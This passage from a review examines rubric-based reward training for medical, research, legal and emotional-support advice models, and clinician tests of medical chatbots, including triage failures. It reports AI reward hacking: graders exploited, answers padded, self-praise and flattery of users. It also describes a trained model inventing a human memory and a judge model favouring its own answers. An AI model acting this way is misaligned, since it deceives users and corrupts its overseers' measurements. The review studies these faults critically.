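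The test uses a more thorough version of the fact-checker that supplied the reward, so mistakes in the search agent's judgement could make M3 look more accurate than it is. The test also divides errors by the number of claims. The developers consider this measure too easy to dilute in training, and they give no claim counts for the four models. In a check of the small model that splits answers into claims, it found about 47 claims per answer. With that many claims, a rate of 2.45% would still mean about one refuted claim per answer.

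That small model also found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, so many errors probably never reached the search agent during training. Because one training step could produce thousands of claims, the developers stored earlier verdicts and reused them for claims with a similar meaning, which cut outside searches by about 85%. They acknowledge that this can confuse doses. For example, a claim about paracetamol at 50 milligrams per kilogram might receive the "supported" verdict stored for 15 milligrams per kilogram. They say the merging and weighting step handles this, but that step also groups claims by similarity, so it's hard to see how it would separate the two doses. The final test, however, checked every claim afresh.

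M3 also needed a new reward for interviewing patients. When the whole conversation earned a single reward, the policy raised its score by asking redundant questions. Penalising the whole conversation for repetition stopped this but made the questioning disjointed, so M3 reduces the reward only for the exchange at fault. Suppose a conversation earns 0.7 in a group with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An ordinary exchange gets an advantage of +1. For a repeated question, M3 multiplies the reward by 0.1 before calculating the advantage. The reward falls to 0.07 and the advantage to −5.3, while the good questions around it keep their +1. In GPT-5's evaluation of the conversations, this reduced repetition without making the questions less logical.

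M3's simulated patients were also more passive, because M2's livelier ones had made training unstable. The patient interrupts with a question in only a quarter of M3's training conversations. All these results come from Baichuan, but the company has released the model, so others can check them.

### Rewarding precision

Baichuan's fact-checker doesn't penalise a true sentence that is useless to the parent. FORK, the reward that Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose in *Eat Your Precision*, penalises both false and unnecessary sentences. They point out that a rubric score measures *recall*, the share of the listed content that an answer covers. FORK adds *precision*, the share of the answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary.

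To decide what is necessary, the grader matches sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that help to meet it, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. The grader judges correctness separately. With P for precision and C for coverage of the rubric, the reward is

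F = (1 + β²) × P × C / (β² × P + C),

where a β above 1 gives coverage more influence. Suppose a short reply to the parent covers 60% of the rubric, and 8 of its 10 sentences are correct and necessary. A long reply covers 75%, but only 12 of its 40 sentences qualify. With β = 1, the short reply gets 0.69 and the long one 0.43.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical questions with several rewards, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without seeing a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

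| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on criteria about faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two added criteria: necessary, factually correct | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
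| One overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubrics go wrong because they give too little weight to penalties. Increasing that weight barely changed the outcome, as the third row shows. This may be because the rubrics have too few criteria about faults, or because those criteria cover the wrong faults.

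OnlineRubrics, another group's method, adds criteria at every training step by comparing the policy's answer with a control answer, much as M3 adds criteria based on its own answers. In this outside test, it raised the win rate by only a few points on these questions and by 15 points (from 7.1% to 22.1%) on HealthBench. Human experts check M3's new criteria, so the result doesn't apply directly to M3, but it is a reason to doubt that changing the criteria is enough.

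FORK did much better on HealthBench as well, with a win rate of 74.1%. But its answers were no more accurate than the untrained model's. GPT-5.4 rated them 4.81 out of 7 for factual correctness, compared with 4.90 before training. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73 and safety from 5.46 to 6.06. FORK seems to prevent most of the damage that rubric training does to accuracy.

The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Another version of FORK, with precision criteria written before training, won 20.7% of comparisons under the original instructions and 88.6% under different ones. FORK itself won most comparisons under both (68.0% and 84.8%), but no clinician compared the answers.

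The method reduces coverage somewhat, though Ryu and colleagues recovered nearly all of the loss by setting β to 1.25. It also needs several extra judgements for each answer. Their grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has no search tool, so it can detect false sentences only by using medical knowledge from its training.

FORK also makes gaps in the rubric more harmful. An ordinary rubric gives no reward for mentioning a danger sign that nobody listed, but FORK counts the sentence about it as unnecessary and lowers the reward. Ryu and colleagues' main results come from their own tests, but they have published their code.

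### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* addresses the problem of a policy getting better at exploiting its grader. At each training step, the training code ignores a random share of the rubric's criteria but keeps at least three. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The grader already judges the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

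Suppose reply A beats reply B on three criteria worth 1 point each, B beats A on one worth 4, and they tie on the rest. B wins by 1 point under the full rubric. If dropout removes half the criteria at random, B still leads on average, but it loses whenever the 4-point criterion is missing and at least one of the 1-point criteria remains. A reply whose lead is spread over many criteria wins more consistently. The researchers show that dropout doesn't change the average direction of training before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and that it adds the most noise when a reply's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. They offer this only as an intuition for why dropout might slow the learning of shortcuts.

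Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the trained models on HealthBench Hard. The table gives the average scores from steps 400 to 600, after exploitation had begun.

| Parameters | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
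| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score in each run (for the largest model, 31.2 without it and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped). It mainly reduced the later decline, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from it. It also left most of the false credit in place. GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected 37.2% of all test criteria when half the criteria were dropped in training, compared with 40.4% without dropout. At 60% dropout, the average score late in training was slightly lower than without dropout.

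The medical gains may be partly luck. The researchers trained nearly every configuration only once, but they ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. The run in the table averaged 26.2, while the other averaged 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The evidence is stronger for science, where the largest model's late-training average rose from 50.4 to 57.4.

Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward the same thing, which makes dropout less effective. If three criteria all reward a clear layout and the code drops each with a probability of one half, it drops all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons across model sizes and subjects. The 2.8-point gain comes from one pair of runs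 of the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to about 0.9.

Neither version can detect a fault that the rubric leaves out. Random dropping also leaves the criterion about a child who is hard to wake unrewarded in many steps. The researchers suggest always keeping essential criteria, but they haven't tried it. These results, too, come from the team that designed the method.

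### Repairing the rubric before training

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before a policy exploits them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model attack each rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but fails the user. A judge that hasn't seen the rubric confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the criteria until the bad answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

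In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only for "Paris". The attacker answers that Paris is the capital and that it is in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, rubrics written directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the strongest rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. The average rubric hardly grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one set of questions), so the improvement came from better criteria, not simply more of them.

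Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary chat questions and tested them on HealthBench Hard. They averaged the scores for accuracy, completeness and three other qualities, so their figures can't be compared with other HealthBench Hard results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.9 before training, 29.6 after training on the direct rubrics and 32.2 after training on the repaired ones. Its communication score rose from 52.7 to 56.3, whereas InfiMed-ORBIT's medical rubrics had lowered communication quality.

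These results are encouraging, but the rubrics contain no health criteria, so the results don't show whether the method can repair a medical rubric. They also don't show whether the method delays exploitation, because the researchers didn't track the training reward against a stronger grader. The researchers call their evidence on reward hacking indirect.

The main drawback is that each rubric needs several rounds of model calls, although only once, before training. A medical rubric also needs an attacker and a judge with enough medical knowledge. In these experiments, the same underlying model played every role except the grader's. If that model had wrongly learned that bicarbonate has no effect on potassium, it would probably neither attack the gap in the bicarbonate rubric nor confirm the fault if another model pointed it out. Again, the method's developers ran the published tests themselves.

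### Training without a grader

A policy can't exploit a grader that takes no part in training. Training could do without a grader if the policy read the rubric, wrote an answer, and then learned to produce that answer from the question alone. Mahmoud and colleagues' measurements suggest that a policy could learn something this way, because their untrained medical policy scored far higher with the rubric in its prompt than without it.

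Such training would use no grader, so it would avoid false credit and the work of grading every answer. The policy would have to turn the rubric into a good answer, which is easy when a criterion includes the fact to be stated and much harder when it is only "gives a safe dose". What the policy learns would also still depend on the rubric. If the rubric is mostly a list of things to mention, the answers used for training could be just as overlong, and they could still omit a danger sign that nobody listed.

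## Do rubric rewards work for advice outside medicine?

Researchers have also used rubric rewards to train models that plan research or comfort people in distress. These rewards seem to work better when experts agree on what good advice is, when someone can observe how the advice turned out, and when the right answer depends less on the user's values. Medicine meets the first two conditions only moderately well but meets the third better, because nearly every parent of a feverish child wants the same thing.

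### Research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write a research plan for a given goal and its constraints. The researcher decides whether the goal is worth pursuing, and so settles most questions of value before the model writes the plan.

The rubrics came from published papers. Llama-4-Maverick read each paper and picked out up to three new ideas. For each idea, it wrote a description of the goal behind it, 15 criteria and a reference solution. Claude-4-Sonnet cut the criteria to ten and kept the best example from each paper.

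One of these goals is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. One criterion, taken directly from the goal, requires the system to run without manual work. Another requires it to decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of the documentation. That requirement isn't in the goal and presumably comes from the method used in the original paper. A plan with a different but sensible stopping rule could lose the point, much as the cautious answer about bicarbonate lost points for its dose. Still, experts rated 84% of the criteria they checked as necessary for a good plan.

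The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the grader was a frozen copy of the initial policy. For each criterion, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines and listed any it broke, for example by being vague or needlessly expensive. A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words. Goel and colleagues added this limit because plans had grown much longer in early runs.

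In a test on a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, with Claude-4-Sonnet as the judge, training with the full reward raised the share of criteria met from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share rose only to 20.9% without the specific criteria and to 19.8% without the general guidelines, which supports combining the two, at least for research plans. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions lowered the share to 3.4%.

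Then 25 machine-learning experts compared the larger model's plans from before and after training. They covered 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
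| Feasible, without unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

This is better evidence than the medical comparisons by Mahmoud and colleagues, which used models as judges. The word limit also kept the trained policy from winning just by writing more. But the plans followed a familiar pattern of covering more and becoming harder to carry out.

The experts agreed less than the 70% suggests. All three chose the same plan for only 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 of those. If each expert had picked the trained model's plan with a 70% probability on every goal, all three would have agreed on about 37. The experts therefore generally preferred the trained model's plans, but there is little sign that they agreed on which goals it had handled better. This may partly explain why the majority vote of three leading models matched the experts' consensus poorly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.297).

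The gains held under stronger graders for only part of training. The scores from the policy's own frozen copy kept rising throughout, but from about step 120 Claude-4-Sonnet's scores no longer kept pace, and the plans filled with unnecessary detail. The frozen copy also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less so. The human experts' judgments of feasibility suggest that Claude was right. Goel and colleagues avoided the worst of this by using the model from step 100.

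A jury of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet also scored the trained models higher on goals from machine learning, medicine and recent preprints. The abstract gives relative gains of 12–22%, while the main results give 10–15%. Claude had already helped choose the training examples and the stopping point, so its scores weren't independent. A model trained only on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, which suggests that it had learned general planning habits rather than medicine.

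Some evidence suggests that gains from rubric training also transfer more widely. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model's scores rose on four mathematics and science tests with fixed answers, where covering more points earns no credit.

Nobody carried out the plans that the experts compared, so their judgments about which plan was "likely to lead to better results" are still forecasts. Machine learning plans can be carried out given time and computing power, so developers could eventually check this kind of advice against results.

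### Legal and financial questions

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) measured how well existing models answer legal and financial questions, without training any. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience.

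A criterion can check much of this advice because statutes, tax rules and arithmetic exist independently of the person asking. One example deducts points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. The writers were also encouraged to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, partly to make the criteria less subjective. That reduces the problem of correct advice varying by location, although real users often forget to say where they live.

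Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. That is high, but a second specialist had usually already edited the criteria, and it is easier to accept a colleague's criterion than to come up with the same one. The figure also doesn't show whether two lawyers would give a client the same advice.

In a harder test, two experts and several models graded answers to 101 of the tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.813, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them at an average of 0.802. Both figures are higher than the roughly 0.7 that Agnoli and colleagues found on HealthBench. But PRBench's criteria were each written for one task and may be easier to apply than HealthBench's consensus criteria, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that law and finance are more settled than medicine.

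In November 2025 the best models scored 51% in finance and 50% in law, and 39% and 37% on the hardest half of the tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 now leads Scale Labs' finance and law leaderboards with 59.5% and 61.6%. Those are gains of about 9 and 12 points if the leaderboard scores cover all the tasks, and more than 20 points in each field if they cover only the hard ones. The gains don't show whether rubric rewards work in finance or law, since models can improve on a benchmark for many reasons.

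In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite general-knowledge questions into better search queries. They work at the investment company Vanguard and were motivated by finance, but the model doesn't give financial advice.

Their problem was that a reward for simply finding or missing the answer often gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If each rewrite succeeds with probability p, all G rewrites in a group get the same reward with probability

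p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With p = 0.1 and eight rewrites, the chance that all eight get the same reward is 43%. The problem was much worse in the paper's measurements, where only 6.5% of groups contained any difference in reward.

To get finer distinctions, experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the question's intent, keeping its key names, being specific and being well formed. The final reward combined a model's judgments on these criteria with a program's measure of how well the search worked. The table shows how often the top three search results contained the answer.

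| Search query | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Rewriter trained on a find-or-miss reward | 68.0% |
| Rewriter trained on a finer search measure | 71.9% |
| Rewriter trained on search measure and expert rubric | 74.0% |

The rubric reward improved the search by about 2 points compared with leaving the question alone, and two judges that hadn't seen the rubric rated the resulting answers slightly higher. Bansal and colleagues emphasise the 6-point gain over the find-or-miss reward, but that reward had made the search worse than no rewriting. It is encouraging that about 100 expert grades were enough to produce these gains. But the researchers could check the rubric against whether the search found the answer, and a developer training a financial adviser usually has no comparable result.

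### Emotional support

A rubric for replies to someone whose marriage is ending has no statute or dosage to check for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built more than 10,000 rubrics and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples, including creative and empathetic writing tasks. One rubric grades replies on whether they make a genuine connection with the user, offer real insight and are well written. A grader can hardly apply these criteria without relying on its own taste.

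The policy learned to raise its score by opening with praise for the user's question and adding remarks on the quality of its own answer. Wang and colleagues had planted a bonus for self-praise in their grader, but here self-praise appeared without one, so ordinary rubric graders evidently can reward it.

Huang and colleagues examined answers with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a new rubric to penalise the patterns they found. An answer receives zero reward if its first sentence praises the question or if any part of the text comments favourably on the answer itself. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in the reward and let them train for longer, but they give no figures for how common such praise was before or afterwards.

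The rule is easy to apply because it is narrow. "What a thoughtful question" scores zero, but "You're right to cut your sister off" passes because it praises the user's decision rather than her question, even though this kind of flattery could do her much more harm.

On seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, the average score rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The score on EQ-Bench3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play, rose from 73.4 to 79.6. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered two instruction-following scores by about 6 points each, a trade-off the researchers call a seesaw. They therefore trained on instruction following first and empathy later.

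One of their sample answers is more troubling than the trade-off. Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it was an AI and had no such moments. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. Huang and colleagues present this as a more human style. The rubric they show for it requires authenticity and penalises anything that sounds like an AI, but has no criterion for whether the story is true. A grieving user might well feel less alone because the model had deceived her into thinking it had also lost someone.

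Another difficulty is that people need different things at different points in a conversation. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model write a new rubric for every turn. Their system, CARE, scores each reply on understanding the user's situation, responding to their feelings and helping them move forward. The weights and detailed criteria change as the conversation develops.

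Suppose a reply scores 0.5 for understanding, 0.9 for feelings and 0.3 for helping the user move forward. Early in the conversation, with made-up weights of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, its reward is 0.71. Later the user asks what she should do, and the weights become 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. The same reply would get 0.48.

The model that writes the rubrics was trained partly on 2,800 pairs of replies, each with a preferred reply chosen by a majority of three annotators. It earned more reward when its rubric gave the preferred reply a higher score. CARE's criteria rest partly on what people liked, as in RLHF, unlike a criterion about aspirin and chickenpox, which rests on medical evidence. On 166 new pairs, the rubrics scored the preferred reply higher 59.4% of the time and the other reply higher 29.1% of the time. The rest were ties.

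The researchers used CARE to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology then chose the best of three replies without knowing which model had written them. They picked CARE's 51.5% of the time, and replies from two earlier training methods 24.6% and 23.9% of the time. CARE also led in conversations with simulated users, whichever of three models was the judge, but the share of its conversations judged successful ranged from 30% with GPT-5.5 to 72% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 88% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results support the claim that CARE is better than the two earlier methods, but they don't show whether it is good enough for people in distress. HealthBench has too few conversations about mental health crises to show that either.

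The annotators were also judging replies to other people's problems, and nobody followed up to see whether the advice helped. The researchers warn that a reward that adapts to the user can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and say developers should watch for manipulation and over-reliance.

### When the right answer depends on the user

The table compares the four kinds of advice. The judgements in the last two columns are rough.

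| Advice | Do experts agree? | Can anyone observe the outcome? | Does the answer depend on the user's values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Often, but physicians disagreed in 22.5% of HealthBench cases | Sometimes, though many patients recover whatever the advice | For some choices, such as a risky operation |
| Research plans | More on what a plan needs than on which plan is better | Yes, if someone runs the study | Mostly settled by the stated goal |
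| Legal and financial | Largely, on individual criteria | Often, but luck plays a large part | Often, because clients differ in how much risk they accept |
| Emotional support | Unclear; model judges differ widely | Rarely, beyond the user's mood at the end | Nearly always |

Chen and colleagues distinguish criteria based on outside knowledge, such as statutes or financial guidelines, from criteria based on the task itself or on models' earlier answers. Outside knowledge lets a grader correct a user who is wrong about the law, but the grader can't use it to decide whether she should sue her brother over their mother's house. A grader can use a rubric to check that the reply gives the deadline for a claim, the likely costs and the chance of losing, but the user has to decide how much the money matters compared with the relationship.

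A rubric writer could include "recommends settling out of court", but the policy would then learn the writer's priorities. Majority votes have a similar effect. If two in three annotators prefer comfort to practical steps, the reward pushes the policy towards comfort, even for users who wanted the steps. CARE's changing weights help when the user's messages reveal what she needs, but they adapt to her mood and the stage of the conversation, and two equally upset people may still have different goals in life.

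The alternative is to reward how the reply handles the decision, with criteria such as "asks what matters most to her" or "explains what she would give up with each option". Lawyers, doctors and counsellors could probably agree on such criteria even when they disagreed about the decision. But empty words can easily satisfy these criteria. A policy could add "it depends on your priorities" to every reply, and a grader that credits vague mentions would accept it.

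## Are the models more reliable with real clinicians and patients?

Language models have done nearly all the grading of medical models trained with rubrics. Clinicians who read answers without knowing their source, and patients who act on the answers, can reveal faults that these graders share. So far, studies with clinicians and patients have mostly tested commercial products, whose developers disclose little about training, and their results conflict on which products are best.

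### Two blinded comparisons with opposite winners

Researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products built for clinicians, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Dennstädt's *Medicine*, a report for the German site heise, describes the most realistic part of the study, which used 100 questions that doctors had put to a GPT system at NYU Langone. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer.

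| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

HealthBench ranked the five systems in almost the same order as the physicians did, with only GPT-5.2 and Gemini swapped. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general models also led on most individual questions, so a few bad answers don't explain the gap between the general and specialized models.

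This is good news for HealthBench, but only up to a point. MedQA, which contains no advice at all, matched the physicians' order exactly, so any test of general ability might have done as well. And within the top group, GPT-5.2 led Gemini by 8.7 points on HealthBench while the physicians rated it 0.08 lower. A developer who uses rubric scores to choose between two versions of one model needs them to be right about differences of that kind. (GPT-5.2's 88 is also far above the 63.3 that Baichuan reported for it. The NYU team used 500 of the conversations and a panel of three models as the grader.)

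The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but their written comments often mentioned safety-relevant omissions by OpenEvidence and Google AI Overview. UpToDate refused 19% of the questions, compared with 1–3% for the general models.

According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study, claiming that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann, who led the study, said that they had disclosed their interests as the journal required. Peer reviewers had separately raised the concern that general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training, so the researchers added the 100 clinical questions. That part of the study is much harder to dismiss. The MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who was not involved, told Spichak that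 overall ratings favour general models because they write more fluently.

A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), soon reached the opposite result. It used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. In blind comparisons, 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties. The table gives each system's *win difference*, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

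| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence ran the survey, emailing 12,000 physicians and paying the 1.2% who completed the evaluation. The researchers have no ties to the company, chose their analysis in advance and published the data. But in each study the questions came from users of one kind of product, and that kind of product won. Doctors may well ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a reference tool.

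The choice of questions can't fully explain OpenEvidence's lead, because it also led by 14.1 points on accuracy on 187 questions from HealthBench. In the NYU study, it trailed GPT-5.2 by 25 points when model graders applied HealthBench's rubrics. The model versions and question samples differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that physicians comparing two answers may want something other than what the rubrics measure.

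Answer length may partly explain this result. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. The physicians also spent a median of only 127 seconds per submission, hardly enough time to check a dose in two long answers. When two of them rated the same pair, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time, but agreement was low after correcting for chance, with weighted kappas between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify.

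In a third blinded comparison, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, clinicians at several centres rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is certified as a medical device in the EU. Together, the three studies make it fairly likely that general models are at least competitive with the specialised products, but they don't settle the ranking.

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 make the same comparisons as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. Kendall's tau between their rankings and the physicians' averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. Pooling the three models gave −0.07. With only four systems to rank, one swapped pair changes tau by 0.33, so the exact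 values mean little.

Still, this weakens the evidence that rubric training makes medical answers worse overall, because that evidence came from models judging without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges did have an easier task than ranking four strong systems, since the answers before and after training differed greatly. It is unclear whether physicians would agree with those judges.

### What a 99.6% safety rating can miss

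OpenAI had physicians review ChatGPT for Clinicians before its launch in April 2026. They tested 6,924 conversations in their daily work and, as The Decoder reports, rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. TechTarget quotes OpenAI calling them "physician advisors", so they were already working with the company.

If each conversation had one rated response, about 28 responses failed. An average like this can hide a serious weakness in rare cases. If 1% of the conversations, about 69, concerned an emergency, all 28 failures could have been among them. The model would then have failed about 40% of the emergencies and still scored 99.6% overall.

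The rating also has no comparison, so it doesn't show how many answers from an older model or a colleague the same physicians would have passed. An answer that is "safe and accurate" may still be incomplete. Much like the raters in RLHF, a doctor who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer will have trouble noticing that the reply is wrong.

A smaller check avoided some of these problems by setting the standard in advance. For 355 examples, three independent doctors each named the correct sources, and ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human doctors did. But a reply can cite the right guideline and still misstate it.

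### How often chatbots miss an emergency

*Triage* means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and *undertriage* means recommending less urgent care than the case requires. Triage is a good test of advice because the answer is short, physicians can agree on it beforehand, and a mistake can be fatal.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. It had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct levels using clinical guidelines.

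ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It also recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of the cases that people could safely watch at home, though it sent none of those to an emergency department.

The headline figure of 52% rests on only two illnesses, each described with and without test results. One was ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the other was an asthma attack in a 36-year-old man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never undertriaged. The system seems to recognise textbook emergencies but miss some that are still developing. In one asthma reply, it identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then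 discounted it because the man could still speak in full sentences.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the result came from the test itself in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they gave the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the wording and answer format. They used only the basic version of each case, on which ChatGPT Health had undertriaged one in four emergencies.

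| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | A single letter | 21% |

All the undertriaged free-text answers told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no same-day level, so the two models that sorted the answers put them under "24–48 hours". In an earlier experiment with a differently written asthma case, the format had the reverse effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the letter for emergency care in none of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in prose. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 attempts by letter and all 25 in prose, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time in both formats.

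So 52% isn't the general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. The asthma failures are still a warning, because a man whose inhaler has failed four times needs help now, and advice to get help "today" could lead him to wait too long.

In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice also depended on something the patient was asked to check or report, such as whether he could finish a sentence. A test that ends after one reply can't show whether the next exchange would have corrected an error. It also gives the model clear facts that a frightened person may leave out. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which members of the public under-reported symptoms and misapplied correct advice, so they consider their own test lenient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients can at least be asked follow-up questions. A benchmark of written cases can't settle this dispute, because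 the answer depends on what people actually type and do.

Newer models undertriaged less often on a different set of cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* was a blinded test on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT-5.5 listed all the expected warning signs in 44 of the 50. The undertriage rates, 8% to 22%, are much lower than 52%, but the cases differ too much to say how far the models have improved.

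A user can't rely on a model's confidence to catch such errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 written cases and asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. The chatbots answered "high" in 95.6% of these ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies they undertriaged.

### Small changes to a question

A reliable model shouldn't change its recommendation over a detail that doesn't matter. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. In cases where two adjacent levels were both defensible, the remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 shifted recommendations, 30 were still medically acceptable, so the remark mattered less than the fourfold increase suggests.

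A more alarming result concerned a 27-year-old who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show such users a banner with a crisis line. It showed the banner for all 16 versions of his message without test results, but for none of the 16 that included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. The researchers then added five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Only 4 of the 14 descriptions they tested in total triggered the banner.

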